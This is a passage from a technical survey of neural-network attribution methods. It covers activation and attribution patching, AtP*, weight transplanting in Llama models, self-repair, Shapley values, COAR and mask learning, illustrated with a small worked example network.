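The counterfactual column is a reasonable standard for comparison because changing only the names causes little spoofing. But the method requires a second prompt that matches the first almost word for word, and many behaviours have no such prompt. Li and Janson also note that a counterfactual activation can still carry useful information about the original prompt, since the two prompts share most of their words.

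Optimal ablation can miss what a component contributes equally on every input, because the constant can supply it. If a component makes a model write in capitals by producing the same output on every prompt, a constant reproduces that output and the component scores zero. Mean ablation has the same problem. For a behaviour that is a constant tendency, zero or another checkpoint is the better reference.

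### Activation patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with the same kind of prompt. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the bag to someone, so the answer is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The target function is the output score of "Mary" minus that of "John".

The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and replaces one activation with its stored value. The rest of the run continues as usual, and the resulting change in the target function is that activation's score. Scoring each additional activation takes another run on the corrupted prompt.

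Nanda overwrote the residual stream at one position and one layer at a time. In the early layers, this made a difference only at the position of the second subject, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final word. This shows where the information about the name travels, but not what the model computes from it. It also can't show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. Using a single pair of prompts can also be misleading. In this example, a fixed bias towards "John" shifts the scores by about 1, a third of the total difference of 3, and it cancels only if the researcher also runs the pair with the roles swapped.

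Patching can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. This is a form of ablation that tests whether a component is necessary. Nanda considers the sufficiency test the stronger evidence, though the backup and product terms above show that neither test is enough alone.

The computation required depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. If each neuron at each position in the text counts separately, a 1,024-token prompt gives 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*).

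### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces these runs with a gradient:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of F with respect to the activation, taken in the corrupted run

Attribution patching uses the first term of the Taylor expansion again, with an activation in place of a weight. It needs two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the gradients, however many components there are. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, patching each head at each of 100 positions takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, which makes it about 30,000 times faster.

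The approximation is decent for small pieces such as the output of one head, and poor for large ones such as the whole residual stream. Nanda therefore recommends using it to list candidates, then checking them by real patching. This check exposes false positives, so they do little harm, but false negatives are worse because nobody checks a component near the bottom of the list.

### False negatives and AtP*

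Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of false negatives. One is a function that is flat at the starting point but not further away. In the example network at x = 1, the gradient with respect to the activation v·x is zero because u·x is larger. Overwriting v·x with 7.8, its value at x = 2, raises y by 3.8, but attribution patching estimates no change. In transformers this happens in attention. A head compares a query vector with key vectors, and the softmax function turns the results into each position's share of attention. If one position already gets nearly all the attention, a tiny change to a query or key has almost no effect, but a full patch may redirect the attention completely.

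The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. A gradient estimate that puts the indirect effect at −10 gives a total of zero.

The improved method, AtP*, addresses each cause. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention proportions exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after that, which takes less compute than two forward passes for the whole model. To prevent cancellation, it blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer.

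Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer than all the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP* needed fewer still. The attention remedy made the larger difference for queries and keys. Averaging over many prompts reduced cancellation by itself, so they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a set of prompts. They also patched random subsets of the low-ranked components to put a statistical upper limit on the largest effect AtP* could have missed.

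These tests check only the order of the components, not the accuracy of their scores, and they treat activation patching as the truth. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that activation patching gives a component a low score when later components compensate for its loss, so a shortcut that matched it perfectly would still overlook these backups.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the remaining error to the part of the network after the patched component. They measured how strongly the output curves as a neuron's input changes, and found this curvature to be 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function. The two were almost uncorrelated. They think this explains why earlier remedies, including AtP*, fall short. The criticism applies to the attention remedy, which recalculates only the next step, but less clearly to the other remedy, which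 changes how the gradient passes through later layers.

Their correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, either in one step or in several smaller ones. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
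| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The correction works very well in some cases but hardly at all for facts, where the researchers corrupted the prompt by inserting a random token. In the Pythia case, the activations changed so much that a single step overshot. For one attention head in GPT-2, attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th instead of 7th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

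Each corrected component needs an extra backward pass, which uses up much of the computation saved. Zhang and Wang therefore correct only the components whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. On GPT-2, this achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the fact that attribution patching's errors on a single prompt have the same sign for many components. They patch a small sample of components exactly, shift all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, and use the rest of the budget to check the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, the average error for neurons was 17 to 26 per cent lower in Gemma-2-9B and 14 to 18 per cent lower in Qwen3-32B than if they had used the same time only for checking.

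Adding the same constant to every unmeasured estimate improves the size of the scores more than the ranking, because it cannot change the order of those estimates and both strategies already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. A second version learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts, which could change the order. It cut the error of average scores by 75 to 79 per cent on factual prompts but raised it by 52 per cent for one model on indirect objects. It did not reliably find more of the top ten.

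### Transplanting weights

These refinements all reduce the computation needed to find which activations matter, or make the results more accurate, but finding the weights behind a change in behaviour requires transplanting the weights themselves.

Suppose an earlier checkpoint of the example network had a = 1 and b = 2, with the other weights as they are now. At x = 1 it gave y = 7, and the present network gives 11. Transplanting present weights into the earlier checkpoint recovers part of the gap of 4:

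| Transplanted weights | New y | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 0.5 |
| b | 8 | 0.25 |
| a and b | 11 | 1 |
| c, u or v | 7 | 0 |

The shares for a and b add up to only 0.75, because the last quarter appears only when both weights change. In the other direction, putting the old a back into the present network removes 0.75 of the gap and putting the old b back removes 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The weight a ranks first in both experiments, but neither experiment divides the change into shares that add up to the whole. The unchanged weights c, u and v score zero, although they supply 5 of the 11.

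Activation patching gives a different result for the same pair of checkpoints. Replacing the product a·b·x with its current value recovers the whole gap, because that activation contains the effects of both changes.

Nief, Reber and colleagues avoid this problem by transplanting weights (*Dynamic Weight Grafting*, 2025). They fine-tuned four language models on made-up facts about which actors appear together in films, then transplanted parts of the fine-tuned weights into the original models. Their method can change which weights the model uses from one word to the next, for example using fine-tuned weights only while it processes the last word of the prompt.

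Using the fine-tuned weights only for the first actor's name and the last word nearly restored the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except those two places left accuracy near zero. In some cases one of the two was enough, so the models had partly redundant ways of retrieving a new fact. At the last word, retrieval relied on attention specific to the type of sentence and on fact-specific feed-forward blocks in the final layers. These results depend on which weights the model uses and for which words. An ordinary edit is less selective, because it changes a weight for every word.

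### Weight patching in paired Llama models

Sun and colleagues used transplantation to score every attention head and neuron. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B on six instructions, such as writing everything in capitals, avoiding commas or adding a title. The target function F measures how closely an internal activation vector aligns with the instruction's direction. They measured this at the layer where adding the direction to the base model best restored the behaviour. Other instructions in the benchmark gave directions too weak to use, so the results cover only instructions that a single direction represents well.

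For each component c, they copy its weights from the tuned model into the base model, run the result on the same prompt and compute

recovery score of c = average over prompts x of [ F(base model with c from the tuned model, x) − F(base model, x) ] / [ F(tuned model, x) − F(base model, x) ]

A score of 0 means the transplant made no difference, and a score of 1 means it closed the gap. Because the division happens before the averaging, a prompt on which the two models barely differ can disproportionately affect the average.

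Transplanting a neuron includes all the weights that determine when it activates and what it adds to the residual stream. Transplanting a head includes only its query and output weights, because in the newer Llama models several heads share the same key and value weights. Head scores therefore cannot reflect changes that fine-tuning made to those shared weights.

The first-order version needs no transplants:

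approximate recovery score of c = average over prompts x of [ sum over weights p in c of (tuned p − base p) · ∂F/∂p ] / [ F(tuned model, x) − F(base model, x) ]

The gradients come from the base model. In the small case above, this formula gives 0.5 for a and 0.25 for b, which are the exact scores, because y is linear in each weight. In the Llama models the agreement is only partial:

| Model | Overlap of top 20 heads | Time for heads, exact and gradient | Overlap of top 1,000 neurons | Time for neurons, exact and gradient |
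|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66% | 6.4 minutes, 4.0 seconds | 80% | 25 hours, 5.9 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 18 minutes, 4.6 seconds | 53% | 5.6 days, 5.2 seconds |
| Llama-2-13B | 66% | 52 minutes, 15.5 seconds | 49% | 20 days, 28 seconds |

All the overlaps are far above chance, which would be at most 3 per cent for heads and less than 0.5 per cent for neurons. Exact scoring of heads takes so little compute that there is little reason to accept a list with a third of the entries wrong. For neurons, the shortcut is up to about 90,000 times faster, and exact scoring of every neuron is rarely practical. But in the largest model the shortcut misses half of the true top 1,000. Part of the decline in overlap with model size may come from the stricter cut-off, since 1,000 neurons are 0.44 per cent of the neurons in the smallest model and 0.18 per cent in the largest. Sun and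 colleagues use the shortcut for screening and confirm the top candidates by exact transplants, which removes false positives but cannot recover neurons that the shortcut missed.

Sun and colleagues also ran activation patching, copying activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompt. The resulting map was very different from the one produced by weight patching. Activation patching favoured middle-layer attention heads and nearby neurons, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers.

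The likely reason is that a middle-layer head in the tuned model collects signals from many earlier neurons. Copying its activation into the base model brings all those signals along, but copying only its weights gives it little to collect, because the base model's early neurons don't produce those signals. Copying an early neuron's weights, however, changes what it writes to the residual stream, and the base model's later layers can already use some of that change.

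Further experiments on the capital-letters task fit this explanation. Ablating a few of the heads identified by activation patching badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model achieved little, so these heads are necessary but not sufficient. The early neurons did well in both tests. Sun and colleagues also traced the 20 top heads back to the neurons that supply them. These neurons overlapped with those from weight patching by about 35 per cent on average, and by more than 50 per cent for the best-matching head. The two methods are not fully independent, however, because the tracing also multiplies weight differences by gradients.

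Another comparison favours weight patching by design, because it measures how much behaviour transplanted weights restore, which is close to what weight patching itself scores. Transplanting the top 5 per cent of heads and neurons restored a substantial part of the models' instruction following, and the components chosen by weight patching restored more than those chosen by activation patching. The tests of task specificity are more informative. When Sun and colleagues transplanted the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction, recovery was usually strongest for that instruction. The contrast between heads and neurons also appeared in Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models.

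Ablating a fairly small group of the early neurons made performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Scoring each neuron separately cannot capture this group effect.

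## Scores from testing many parts together

In the Llama experiments, scoring parts one at a time missed the group effect of the early neurons. In the example network, it misses the backup pair when the researcher removes weights, and the product when the researcher restores them. Researchers have to change several parts at once to detect such interactions.

### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed backups in a language model, parts that compensate when others are removed, while mapping how GPT-2 Small decides between "Mary" and "John" in the indirect-object task. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that removing these three heads reduced the right name's scoring margin over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads roughly tripled their direct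 contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answering factual prompts. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer could take over part of its role. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons during training and so rewards redundancy. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for backups.

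Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They compared what a head adds directly to the score of the correct next token with how far that score falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. In several model families, this repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct contribution that was lost. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by its own size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda thought it unlikely that self-repair has a single explanation.

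*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the parts that seem to compensate when another part is removed were active all along, as counterweights. Suppose one part adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later part always subtracts 60 per cent of whatever the first one added. Removing the first part then lowers the score by only 4. The later part seems to have repaired 6 of the lost 10, but it is still following the same rule.

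The researchers tested the idea on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half the total effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting the neurons, and measured the contribution of later parts at each step. An emergency backup would do nothing until the signal was lost, while a counterweight's contribution would change linearly. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three steps also predicted the contributions at the steps in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response.

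This is good evidence that much apparent repair is a constant opposing force. It could also explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda saw, since setting a part to zero or to its mean removes a different amount of signal on each prompt. But the main experiments covered only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 parts for their links to words about truth and falsity.

A counterweight has a measurable effect in the intact model, but a dormant backup does not. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring each part in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant part. For example, at x = 1 the weight v has a gradient and an ablation score of zero, as would a weight connected to nothing.

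Backups and joint effects both distort rankings in real models. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, scored the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small in two ways. Restoring the strongest name mover in a corrupted run raised the margin by 2.58, but corrupting it in a clean run lowered the margin by only 0.29, so it ranked first by restoring and 12th by corrupting. Nine heads that detect the repeated name and pass on its position showed the opposite pattern, like a and b. All nine ranked in the top 26 by corrupting, but only one did by restoring.

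Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, examined components of small number-sorting transformers that had large gradients but seemed unimportant when removed alone. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, and removing them all at once lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as a 14-fold difference, but the ratio compares the whole group with a single component. The ten networks contained 35 such attention heads, an average of 3.5 each, so the joint loss was probably closer to four times the sum of the separate losses.

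### Functional contribution analysis

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because they often infer what a part of the brain does from what is lost when that part is damaged. *Who Does What?* (Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, 2000) describes an algorithm that estimates each element's contribution from a small set of lesions and then predicts the effect of damaging several elements at once.

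Functional contribution analysis, which Aharonov-Barki and colleagues published in 2003, defines a good score as one that accurately predicts the effects of multiple lesions. They tested it on networks controlling simulated agents that had evolved to perform a task. The scores were stable and predicted these effects significantly better than scores from single lesions did. The researchers also scored individual connections, the equivalent of weights, and used the results to outline the network's functional backbone. They concluded that even simple neural systems require experiments with multiple lesions.

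*Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) used the same kind of data but based the contributions on Shapley values, which follow from explicit rules for dividing credit.

### Shapley values

In game theory, the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players. For a network, the players are the components and the winnings are the target function. The calculation starts with every component at its reference value and restores them one by one in some order. A component's contribution is the change in the target function when its turn comes, and its Shapley value is the average of this contribution over all possible orders:

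φ_i = (1/n!) × sum over all orders R of [ V(S_i(R) ∪ {i}) − V(S_i(R)) ]

Here n is the number of components, S_i(R) is the set of components restored before i in the order R, and V(S) is the target function when only the components in S are intact.

In the example network, a contributes nothing if it comes before b and 6 if it comes after. Each case happens in half of the orders, so the average is 3. Likewise, u contributes 4 if it comes before v and 0.1 if it comes after.

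| Score at x = 1, reference value zero | a | b | c | u | v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored first | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Restored last (the same as single ablation) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 13.1 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.95 | 11 |

The Shapley values add up to 11 because every order of adding the parts starts from the empty network, where y = 0, and ends with the complete one. They also detect the backup, which integrated gradients missed. But they give u and v almost equal scores, although the intact network uses only u for this input. This is because a Shapley value averages a part's contribution over many damaged versions of the network as well as the intact one.

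Here the Shapley value is exactly halfway between the other two scores. This holds whenever parts interact only in pairs, so in those cases two runs per component are enough to compute it. It does not hold when three or more parts depend on one another.

According to Dixit and colleagues, the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The scores must add up to the total. A part that never changes anything must score zero, and interchangeable parts must score the same. If the target function is the sum of two others, each part's score must be the sum of its scores for those two. These conditions are reasonable, but none of them requires a score to predict the result of a particular ablation.

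The exact calculation needs the value of every subset of components. Five weights have 32 subsets, while 256 components have about 10^77, so in practice researchers average over a random sample of component orders. Each order takes about one run per component and gives one measurement of each component.

Dixit and colleagues used this method on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. They sampled 1,000 orders of the 256 experts, which meant running about 256,000 damaged versions of the model and took just under nine days on one GPU. Sampling 1,000 orders of the 552,960 neurons in Llama-2-13B would take about 553 million runs for a single prompt.

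One expert in an early layer scored highly for arithmetic, language identification and recalling capital cities. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16 per cent, from 87.8 per cent, while removing all seven others in its layer made no significant difference. The arithmetic scores also distinguished important experts from unimportant ones on maths word problems, which had not been used to calculate the scores. The model answered these problems with about 65 per cent accuracy. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced this by 14 per cent, about as much as removing a single high-scoring one, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

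Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, had already scored far more components, the 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3. Two shortcuts each reduced the computation roughly tenfold. In each order, they removed filters from the intact network and stopped once performance had collapsed, since later removals could hardly make it worse. They also stopped measuring a filter once they were confident whether it belonged in the top 100. In a smaller network, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from the slower calculation.

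Removing the top 10 filters of Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. So the network depends heavily on a few filters, but this does not show that those filters could classify images without the rest.

### COAR

Shah and colleagues returned to prediction as the goal. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), sets a random 5 or 10 per cent of the components to zero, records the output for an image, and repeats this many times with different random sets. Linear regression then finds the scores w_i and the constant b that best fit the results:

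predicted output = b + sum of w_i over the components left in place

They tested COAR mainly on three image classifiers, with a separate set of scores for each image:

| Model and images | Components | Share removed | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

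The researchers then removed new random sets and compared the real outputs with the predictions. For ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.65, which means that the scores account for only about 42 per cent of the variation between random ablations. Single ablation, the best of the four alternatives, reached 0.34, and two methods based on integrated gradients had low correlations for all three models. COAR still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer random sets, so its advantage does not come only from using more runs. It also made useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

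The predictions become less accurate when the test removes a different share of the network than was removed for fitting. For ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 with 10 per cent of the filters removed to 0.70 at 12.5 per cent and 0.68 at 15 per cent. Shah and colleagues call this a graceful decline, although 15 per cent is still fairly close to the share used for fitting.

The example network shows why the share matters. If each weight has the same independent chance of removal, regression gives these scores:

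| Chance of removal | a | b | c | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 | 5.4 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.05 | 1.95 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.61 | 3.51 |

At 50 per cent removal, the scores equal the Shapley values, again because these weights interact only in pairs. At 10 per cent, they are close to the single-ablation scores, and u and v fall below c because they are removed together in only one random set out of a hundred. COAR's usual settings would therefore give low scores to a pair of backups. Removing more of the network would raise their scores, but a large network missing half its parts may not work at all. Learned masks avoid this trade-off by searching for informative combinations instead of drawing them at random.

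### The limits of additive scores

Adding up scores can't predict the effect of every ablation, however carefully researchers calculate the scores. The Shapley values correctly predict a loss of 6 for removing a and b together, and 4 for removing u and v together. But they predict a loss of 3 for removing a alone, when the true loss is 6, and 2.05 for removing u alone, when the true loss is 0.1.

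No other scores would solve the problem, because removing a, removing b and removing both each lower performance by 6. Scores of 6 each are right for the single weights but predict a drop of 12 for the pair, and scores of 3 each are right only for the pair. The best compromise is 4 each, which is wrong by 2 in all three cases.

A single score also doesn't show whether a weight acts alone or depends on others. A weight that always added 3 on its own would have the same Shapley value as a, which adds nothing without b. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) makes a similar argument about scores for pairs of input features. In its example, three features carry information only when all three are present. Some pair scores are zero for these features and others are ±1/4, but neither kind shows that the whole effect comes from the three acting together.

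In GPT-2 Small, even the sign of a group's contribution depends on the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divided the model's 144 attention heads into the 26 in the known indirect-object circuit and the 118 outside it. Ablating the outside heads lowered the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. Ablating all the heads therefore lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the circuit alone.

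Measuring interactions directly provides some of the missing information. The joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses is −6 for a and b, which work only together, and +3.9 for u and v, which back each other up, so its sign distinguishes the two cases. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, and larger groups can interact too.

Gong and colleagues reduce the computation by testing only for interactions with one set of parts, which is already known to perform the task. They measure how much the effect of ablating each candidate part outside the set grows when this set is removed. In the example network, removing u raises the score of v from 0 to 3.9. The method needs only two runs per candidate on each input, and it captures every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, including those that involve several parts at once.

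For the name movers in GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave 40 per cent, so the result depends on removing the right heads. In a broader test, the scores agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases from four kinds of mechanism, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also can be used only once the primary parts are known.

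## Learning a mask that orders the weights

Mask learning searches for a set of components instead of choosing sets at random. The researcher freezes the weights and gives each component a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to keep. Gradient descent then trains these numbers to preserve the behaviour with as few components as possible.

### The objective and its penalty

In its usual form, the search minimises

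average over inputs of L(network under mask m) + λ × (number of components with m_i above 0)

L is a loss that measures how badly the masked network performs the behaviour, and λ is the penalty for keeping one component. A component with mask m_i takes the value m_i × (its own value) + (1 − m_i) × (its reference value). Early versions multiplied the weights by the mask, so the reference value was always zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) instead masked activations, moving each component between its value on a clean prompt and its value on a corrupted one.

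In the example network at x = 1, let L be the shortfall 11 − y, with zero as the reference value. The best mask keeps a, b, c and u if λ is below 1. It keeps a, b and u if λ is between 1 and 3, only u if λ is between 3 and 4, and no weights if λ is above 4. No value of λ produces a set of two weights, so the penalty controls the set's size only indirectly.

The count is also a poor target for gradient descent, because it stays constant except where it jumps. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017) solved this by drawing each mask at random from a "hard concrete" distribution. With commonly used settings, the formula is

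m_i = min(1, max(0, 1.2·σ((log q − log(1 − q) + s_i) / β) − 0.1))

Here s_i is the score that training adjusts, q is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, β controls how sharply the masks cluster at the two ends, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to between 0 and 1. The formula stretches that range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips it back to between 0 and 1, so a mask can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With s_i = 0 and β = 0.5, roughly half of the draws are. The chance that a component's mask is nonzero is σ(s_i + 2.4β), a smooth function of its score, so the sum of these chances can replace the count in the objective.

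The technique is still in use. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applies it to individual weights. *ConSA* (2026) uses it to decide which attention heads need access to the whole text and which need only nearby words. ConSA starts every score at 5 so that training begins close to the original model.

### Masks on individual weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained masks on individual weights to find out whether networks use separate weights for separate functions. They allowed only the values 0 and 1, because a mask of 0.3 would rescale a weight and could change the function the network performs. A binary mask has no useful gradient, so they used the straight-through estimator, which runs the network with the binary mask but backpropagates as if the mask were the continuous value it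 was derived from. Every weight started with a 90 per cent chance of staying in the network, and the final mask kept the weights whose chance ended above 50 per cent.

One experiment used networks that had learned to compute two separate sums, each modulo 100. The operation was the same, so a network could have used the same weights for both, but the masks for the two sums overlapped little. Removing all the weights in the first sum's mask cut accuracy on that sum from 100 to 20 per cent in a feed-forward network and to 2 per cent in a recurrent one. Accuracy on the second sum was still 94 per cent in the feed-forward network and 100 per cent in the recurrent one. In networks trained both to add and to multiply, the mask for multiplication contained 3.8 times as many weights as the mask for addition.

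The masks were also fairly reproducible. When Csordás and colleagues trained two masks for the same task on the same image classifier, 93 per cent of the weights in at least one mask were in both. They note that this figure would be lower in a network with redundant parts, since different runs could select different parts.

### A separate run for each size

According to Arora and colleagues, mask learning takes a lot of compute and is unstable because the penalty needs careful tuning and methods with random or binary masks have to work with estimated gradients. To control the size directly, some methods replace the fixed penalty with a target. If t is the target share of components and s is the current expected share, they add λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)² to the loss and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ to strengthen the penalty for as long as the target is missed. The target usually has to tighten slowly. In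 *Cache Me If You Can* (2025), a study of how much stored context language models need for long texts, this warm-up usually takes more than half of the training steps.

Learning a mask selects a set of components but doesn't rank them reliably. The objective rewards a good boundary between kept and dropped components, but does little to order the components within either group. A researcher can still cut the list at a different point, but *Cache Me If You Can* reports the best performance near the size used in training. Comparing many sizes therefore requires many training runs. Arora and colleagues estimate that such a sweep takes about 50 times as much computation as their own method.

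The sets from different runs need not be nested, with each smaller set inside every larger one, but in practice they nearly are. Across 12 combinations of task and model, an average of 97 per cent of the smaller set also belonged to the larger one for one mask-learning method, and 90 per cent for another. These figures may overstate the agreement between runs, because even a random small set would lie mostly inside a set that contains most of the network. The components were also whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and sets of individual weights may overlap less.

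### Matryoshka attribution

Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, makes nesting part of the training. One run produces a single score per component, and the scores have to work for sets of every size. All N scores start at zero, and each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a budget k at random between 1 and N − 1.
2. Find the number c_k for which the masks m_i = σ(s_i + c_k) add up to k.
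3. Run the network with these masks, which mix each component's own value with its reference value.
4. Compute the loss and adjust every score slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. A budget of 1 gives them masks of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask and never changes their order. The method needs no sparsity penalty, because the budget fixes the sum of the masks. It also needs no straight-through estimator, because the masks are smooth functions of the scores.

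The gradient that drives the update is

∂L/∂s_i = m_i(1 − m_i) · (G_i − Ḡ)

where G_i = (own value − reference value) × (gradient of L with respect to the component's value), and Ḡ is the average of all the G's, weighted by m(1 − m). The subtraction of Ḡ comes from the fixed total, since raising one score pushes all the other masks down a little. A component moves up the ranking if restoring it lowers the loss by more than the average component does. The factor m_i(1 − m_i) is largest at m_i = 0.5, so each step mainly adjusts the components close to the current cut-off.

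### What the first step computes

Arora and colleagues prove that the method starts out as a gradient score. Before the first step all scores are equal, so every mask has the same value, t = k/N. The network is then a fraction t of the way from the reference values to its own values, and the first update changes each score by

−η · t(1 − t) · (G_i(t) − average G(t))

where η is the step size. Apart from the subtraction of the average, this is gradient times difference, measured at that intermediate point.

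The budget is random, so t could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Averaging over the budgets turns the update into an integral along the straight line from reference to trained values:

expected first change = −(η/6) · (I_i − average I), with I_i = ∫₀¹ 6t(1 − t) · G_i(t) dt

up to an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. This is integrated gradients with extra weight on the middle of the path. A different distribution of budgets changes the weighting. Drawing k log-uniformly, which makes small budgets more common, gives the weight 2(1 − t) and so emphasises the end near the reference values.

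Suppose the loss in the example network is −y. The weights a, b, c, u and v have integrals for y of 3, 3, 1, 4 and 0, the same as with ordinary integrated gradients. Subtracting their average, 2.2, gives 0.8, 0.8, −1.2, 1.8 and −2.2, and the scores after one expected step are proportional to these values. With log-uniform budgets, a and b would get only 2 each before the subtraction, because a product contributes little when most of the network is missing.

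From the second step onwards, the masks differ. The gradient for a low-ranked component then measures its effect when the high-ranked ones are mostly present, so the scores can reflect interactions between components. On a benchmark for locating circuits, a version that averaged first steps without updating the masks did about as well as integrated gradients, and the full method did clearly better.

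For small components, the method's success also depended on ε, a small constant in the widely used optimiser Adam. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. If ε is tiny, the first update keeps only the sign of the gradient, so a neuron that helps slightly at most budgets outranks one that helps a lot at a few. The method ranked neurons already known to matter for arithmetic-like tasks no better than chance with the default ε of 10⁻⁸, but very highly with ε = 10⁻² or with plain gradient descent.

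### No order is best at every size

Requiring the sets of weights to be nested can rule out the best set at some sizes. In the example network, with zero as the reference value and x = 1, the best single weight is u, which gives y = 4. The best pair is a and b, which gives y = 6 and does not include u.

| Weights kept | Best set | y with the best set | y with the order u, a, b, c, v | y with the order a, b, u, c, v |
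|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | a, b | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | a, b, u | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | a, b, c, u | 11 | 11 | 11 |

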